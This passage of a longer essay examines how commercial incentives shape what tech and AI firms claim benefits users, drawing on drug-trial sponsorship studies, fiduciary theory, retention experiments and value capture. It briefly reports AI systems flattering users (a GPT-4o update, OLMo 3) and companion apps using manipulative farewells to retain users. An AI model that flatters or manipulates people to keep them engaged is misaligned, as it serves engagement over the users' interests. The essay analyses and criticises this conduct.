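| 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 50%, the same as before |

By the same reasoning, statements that cost a firm money should get extra weight. Suppose we think a harm is 50% likely to be real, and that the firm would admit it 20% of the time if it were real and 1% of the time if it were not. An admission should then raise our confidence in the harm to about 95%. This is why Meta's internal surveys on problematic use deserve more attention than its public praise of connection.

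It is hard to establish whether step 2 holds for a given firm, because nobody can observe what the firm would have believed if the facts had been different. Facebook praised interaction between friends when comments were falling, then turned to strangers' videos when TikTok was growing. This suggests that its account of well-being depended more on the business than on evidence. But the research on comments was real and came before Facebook needed it. If Burke and Kraut had found that comments made people lonelier, Facebook could not have cited their research, though it might have found another reason to want more comments.

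### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine offers a better test because companies and independent researchers often study the same products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device trials by who paid for them. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

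Trials sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent trials reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 sponsored trials would. The conclusions of sponsored trials also matched their own results less often. If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent trials, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored trials. This last comparison rests on only six papers, and Cochrane rated the evidence on favourable conclusions as low quality.

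Standard checks of research methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored trials were no worse on most of them, and more often kept patients and doctors properly unaware of who received which treatment.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that the same psychiatric drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. The paper compared trials of the same drugs against the same alternatives, which rules out much of the possibility that companies simply test better drugs. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a competitor's drug, Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

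Most of the gap came from publication bias. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and adding unpublished trials reduced the gap. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome trial. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had chosen patients or doses to favour their drugs, though they may have biased the trials in ways the data did not record.

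*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and about 80% of those with mixed funding. This comparison is less informative than Oostrom's because it does not hold the drug constant.

The medical evidence suggests that a firm can mislead the public without producing a bad study. Someone who checked each published trial of Effexor might have found nothing wrong. Likewise, the one figure for problematic use that Meta published could be accurate and still give readers too favourable a picture. Technology firms also have more freedom than drug companies, because antidepressant trials generally use standard depression scales, while a firm that studies its own app can choose what to count as a benefit.

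Outside researchers only partly correct for this. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties went undisclosed. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) adds that studies with industry ties were more likely to focus on particular topics. A tie to industry does not make a result wrong, and neither finding measures how far the results favour the platforms. But companies can shape a field by influencing which topics researchers study as well as what they conclude. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that science needs new safeguards and stronger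 existing ones because technology firms have so much of the information and funding.

### The charge of genetic fallacy

A defender of the firms could say that this argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. For example, the chemist August Kekulé was right that benzene has a ring structure, even though he said the idea came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail.

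The debunking argument avoids the fallacy if it stops at step 4. It removes one reason to believe the firm's account, namely that the firm believes it, and leaves every other reason in place. Kekulé's colleagues had excellent reasons to accept the ring once they had tested it, even though his dream gave them none. Likewise, the strength of Burke and Kraut's finding about comments from close friends depends on their data, not on what Facebook wanted to be true. Critics commit the fallacy when they conclude that connection must be bad for people because a firm profits from it.

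Another objection is that nearly everyone has a stake in something, so the argument would cast doubt on almost any claim. Bakers think bread is good for people. The lawyers who accused Meta stood to gain from winning, newspapers that report on Facebook compete with it for advertising, and Anthropic sells a rival to the chatbot whose ads it criticised. Critics' claims therefore need independent support too, but how much a stake reduces trust in a claim should depend on how easily other people can check that claim. A baker's customers can taste the bread, but a person who has used an app for five years cannot see how those years would have gone without it, and the firm holds most of the data that would help.

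### Wronging users without harming them

The debunking argument concerns what outsiders should believe. Lange makes a separate moral claim that a developer wrongs users when its interest in engagement shapes its judgment about them, even if no harm follows. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiaries are entitled to a decision made on their behalf and she had a conflict of interest when she made this one.

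Lange argues that a correction can improve a chatbot's output while the developer keeps both its interest in engagement and its control over every later decision. If he is right, better behaviour from the chatbot is not enough. For example, OpenAI's new tests for sycophancy might catch the next flattering update, but the people who decide what counts as passing would still have a growth target.

Lange applies a three-part rule from fiduciary law. A developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, for instance by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the model's behaviour and by giving independent reviewers access to the reasons for decisions. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity.

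One objection to the comparison with a trustee is that the trustee could have put the money elsewhere with little loss to anyone, whereas a company that must pay for computing power can't avoid having some interest in keeping customers. Suppose that a student knows ChatGPT carries ads, can't afford a plan without them, gets good answers and is never harmed. It is hard to say what wrong OpenAI has done this student, and ending the service for the student's protection would leave the student worse off. The objection can draw on the legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel, who regard fiduciary duties as the contract terms that both sides would have agreed on if they had bargained over them. On that view, a user who would knowingly accept the conflict in return for free access has no complaint.

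Lange replies that fiduciaries owe these duties to whoever depends on their judgment, and that the duties are not limited to the terms the parties agreed on. He does not try to settle the dispute with Easterbrook and Fischel. He restricts his argument to assistants that people rely on over time, so it covers Replika and ChatGPT more clearly than it covers Facebook's feed.

The contractual objection succeeds only if the student knows how the conflict affects the answers. People can't give informed consent to a training signal that only the developer can inspect, as they can to ads they can see. That secrecy is a good reason to demand safeguards before anyone has proved harm, but a weaker reason to say that a service which has helped someone has also wronged them.

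### When retention and users' interests agree

The best evidence in the firms' favour is that serving users well can be profitable. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, includes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only the notifications it judged relevant. Those users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more time there than people who still received every notification. A plausible explanation is that they slowly learned that a notification was worth opening.

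Other platforms have had similar results. YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some protections against clickbait and low-quality pages for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. A team that tested either change for only a few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its long-run effect.

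Cunningham and colleagues found broader support for using signals other than engagement. Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back more than a chronological feed does, but workshop participants generally believed that many measures of quality raise long-term retention further. Several platforms also reported that predicted answers to questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" were correlated with retention, although there was no clear public evidence. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by such answers reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

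These results count against the idea that firms must choose between profit and what is good for users. They also show that platforms give up some engagement for quality, at least in the short run. But platform employees co-wrote both papers, and outsiders cannot check the participants' unpublished results.

### When they come apart

Sigerson and colleagues warn against generalising from the notifications experiment. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions, and that published accounts exaggerate such reversals because they are interesting. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

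In experiments, few changes raise use at first and lower it later, though many would if harmful products commonly drove people away. This suggests either that platforms seldom test changes that would have this effect, or that people often keep using products that have become worse for them. The evidence is incomplete because long experiments are expensive and platforms usually stop the ones that look bad early. Two months may also be too short for users to give up on a product.

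Even a perfect forecast of retention would not measure well-being. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect. A team can therefore detect a small effect on return visits while missing an equally small effect on well-being.

Some people want to use a product less, and a feature that helps them do so lowers engagement. In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), one group of Facebook users received reminders of the goals they had set for their visits. Their median number of visits fell from 29 a day before the experiment to 10 a day after the reminders had stopped. This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed, but some participants said they had got into the habit of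 asking themselves why they were opening Facebook.

A firm can also reduce notifications in a way that serves itself but not its users. Meta (2022) described how Instagram had substantially reduced the number it sent, with no decline in engagement, by choosing those with a "high incremental impact". A notification has a high incremental impact if it changes what the person does. One that wakes a sleeping teenager who then opens the app could qualify, while one sent to someone who was about to open the app anyway would not. People benefit from fewer interruptions, but the system selects the notifications that are hardest to ignore.

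Deadlines matter too. Facebook's reduction in notifications took up to a year to increase use. OpenAI had an end-of-year target for daily users in 2025, so a similar improvement to ChatGPT would have counted against the team that made it.

### Metrics that take over without greed

*Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, offers an explanation that does not depend on revenue. It describes a couple with fitness trackers who, on holiday in Europe, refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps and cancelled dinners because they had not met their daily goals. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than friendship, but the tracker gave them a clear measure of walking and they had no similar measure of friendship.

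He defines value capture as what happens when people or groups with rich or still-developing values encounter a simplified version of those values in their surroundings, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances. It can happen without any reward. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life, and its creators warned that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments still became intensely interested in their rank, although no concrete benefit depended on it.

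Nguyen also describes a subtler form, "application capture", in which people continue to describe their values as before but rely on a metric to determine what meets them. Facebook fits this description well, since it kept talking about meaningful connection while using a points system to determine which interactions were meaningful. The alternative is to use a metric as a tool, regularly checking whether it still serves the original purpose and dropping it if it doesn't.

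The two explanations predict different behaviour. If value capture were the whole explanation, Facebook's staff would have pursued MSI even when it threatened growth. If they put growth first, they would have compromised as soon as MSI lost them users. In India they did put growth first, turning to video once MSI reduced daily use. Yet in April 2020 Zuckerberg was still protecting MSI, although the ranking team had long since given up on it as a way to increase sessions. Value capture explains that decision better than revenue does, unless he had reason to think that MSI helped the business in some other way.

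Revenue and capture can also work together. When they do, revenue helps explain which metrics a firm adopts, and capture explains why staff stop questioning them. Nguyen's example of American law school rankings shows both. Law schools that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants, so administrators had to pursue a higher position even if their own values had not changed. Many prospective students, however, came to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake. Executives who answer to investors are in a position like the administrators', while a new product manager may come to treat the company's metric as a goal in itself, much as the students did with the rankings.

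Users' values can be captured as well. Nguyen gives the example of someone who joins Twitter to connect with people and ends up caring more about likes and followers. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes him making a similar point about social media in a recent interview. Value capture complicates the standard of endorsed preference. If using an app has led someone to care about like counts, they may sincerely say, even on reflection, that they want to keep them visible. Asking users what they want is still better than inferring it from their clicks, but the product may already have influenced their answers.

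### Whether another source of income helps

If revenue biases what firms count as benefit, a different business model should reduce the problem. The cases suggest that a different model more often changes the problem than removes it.

Subscriptions did not prevent the GPT-4o update, because return visits still mattered to OpenAI's growth. Among the companion apps, the three with ads gave manipulative farewells 43% of the time on average, and the two that sold premium extras without ads did so 29% of the time. We would expect this difference if advertising increased manipulation, but Chai, which had ads, had a lower rate than either app without them. Five apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from the apps' other differences.

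A business that buys a product may check results more carefully than an individual user would, and it has little reason to pay for flattery or long, aimless conversations. But its interests can differ from those of the people who use the product. A hospital might be satisfied with an AI tool that makes its cancer specialists more productive, even as their expertise erodes. Charging businesses by use, as Anthropic often does, also gives the seller some reward for longer sessions.

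Public-benefit status does not dictate a company's choices. Flourish has this status, but its charter may not explain its inoffensive farewells. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and has refused advertising. OpenAI reorganised its business as one in October 2025 and announced advertising less than three months later. The status also gives users little power, because under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose.

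Couchsurfing could more easily subtract time on its website from its own score because, as a nonprofit, it had no owners to enrich. Nonprofits still need money, however, and can still measure badly. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic even though it is a nonprofit's model.
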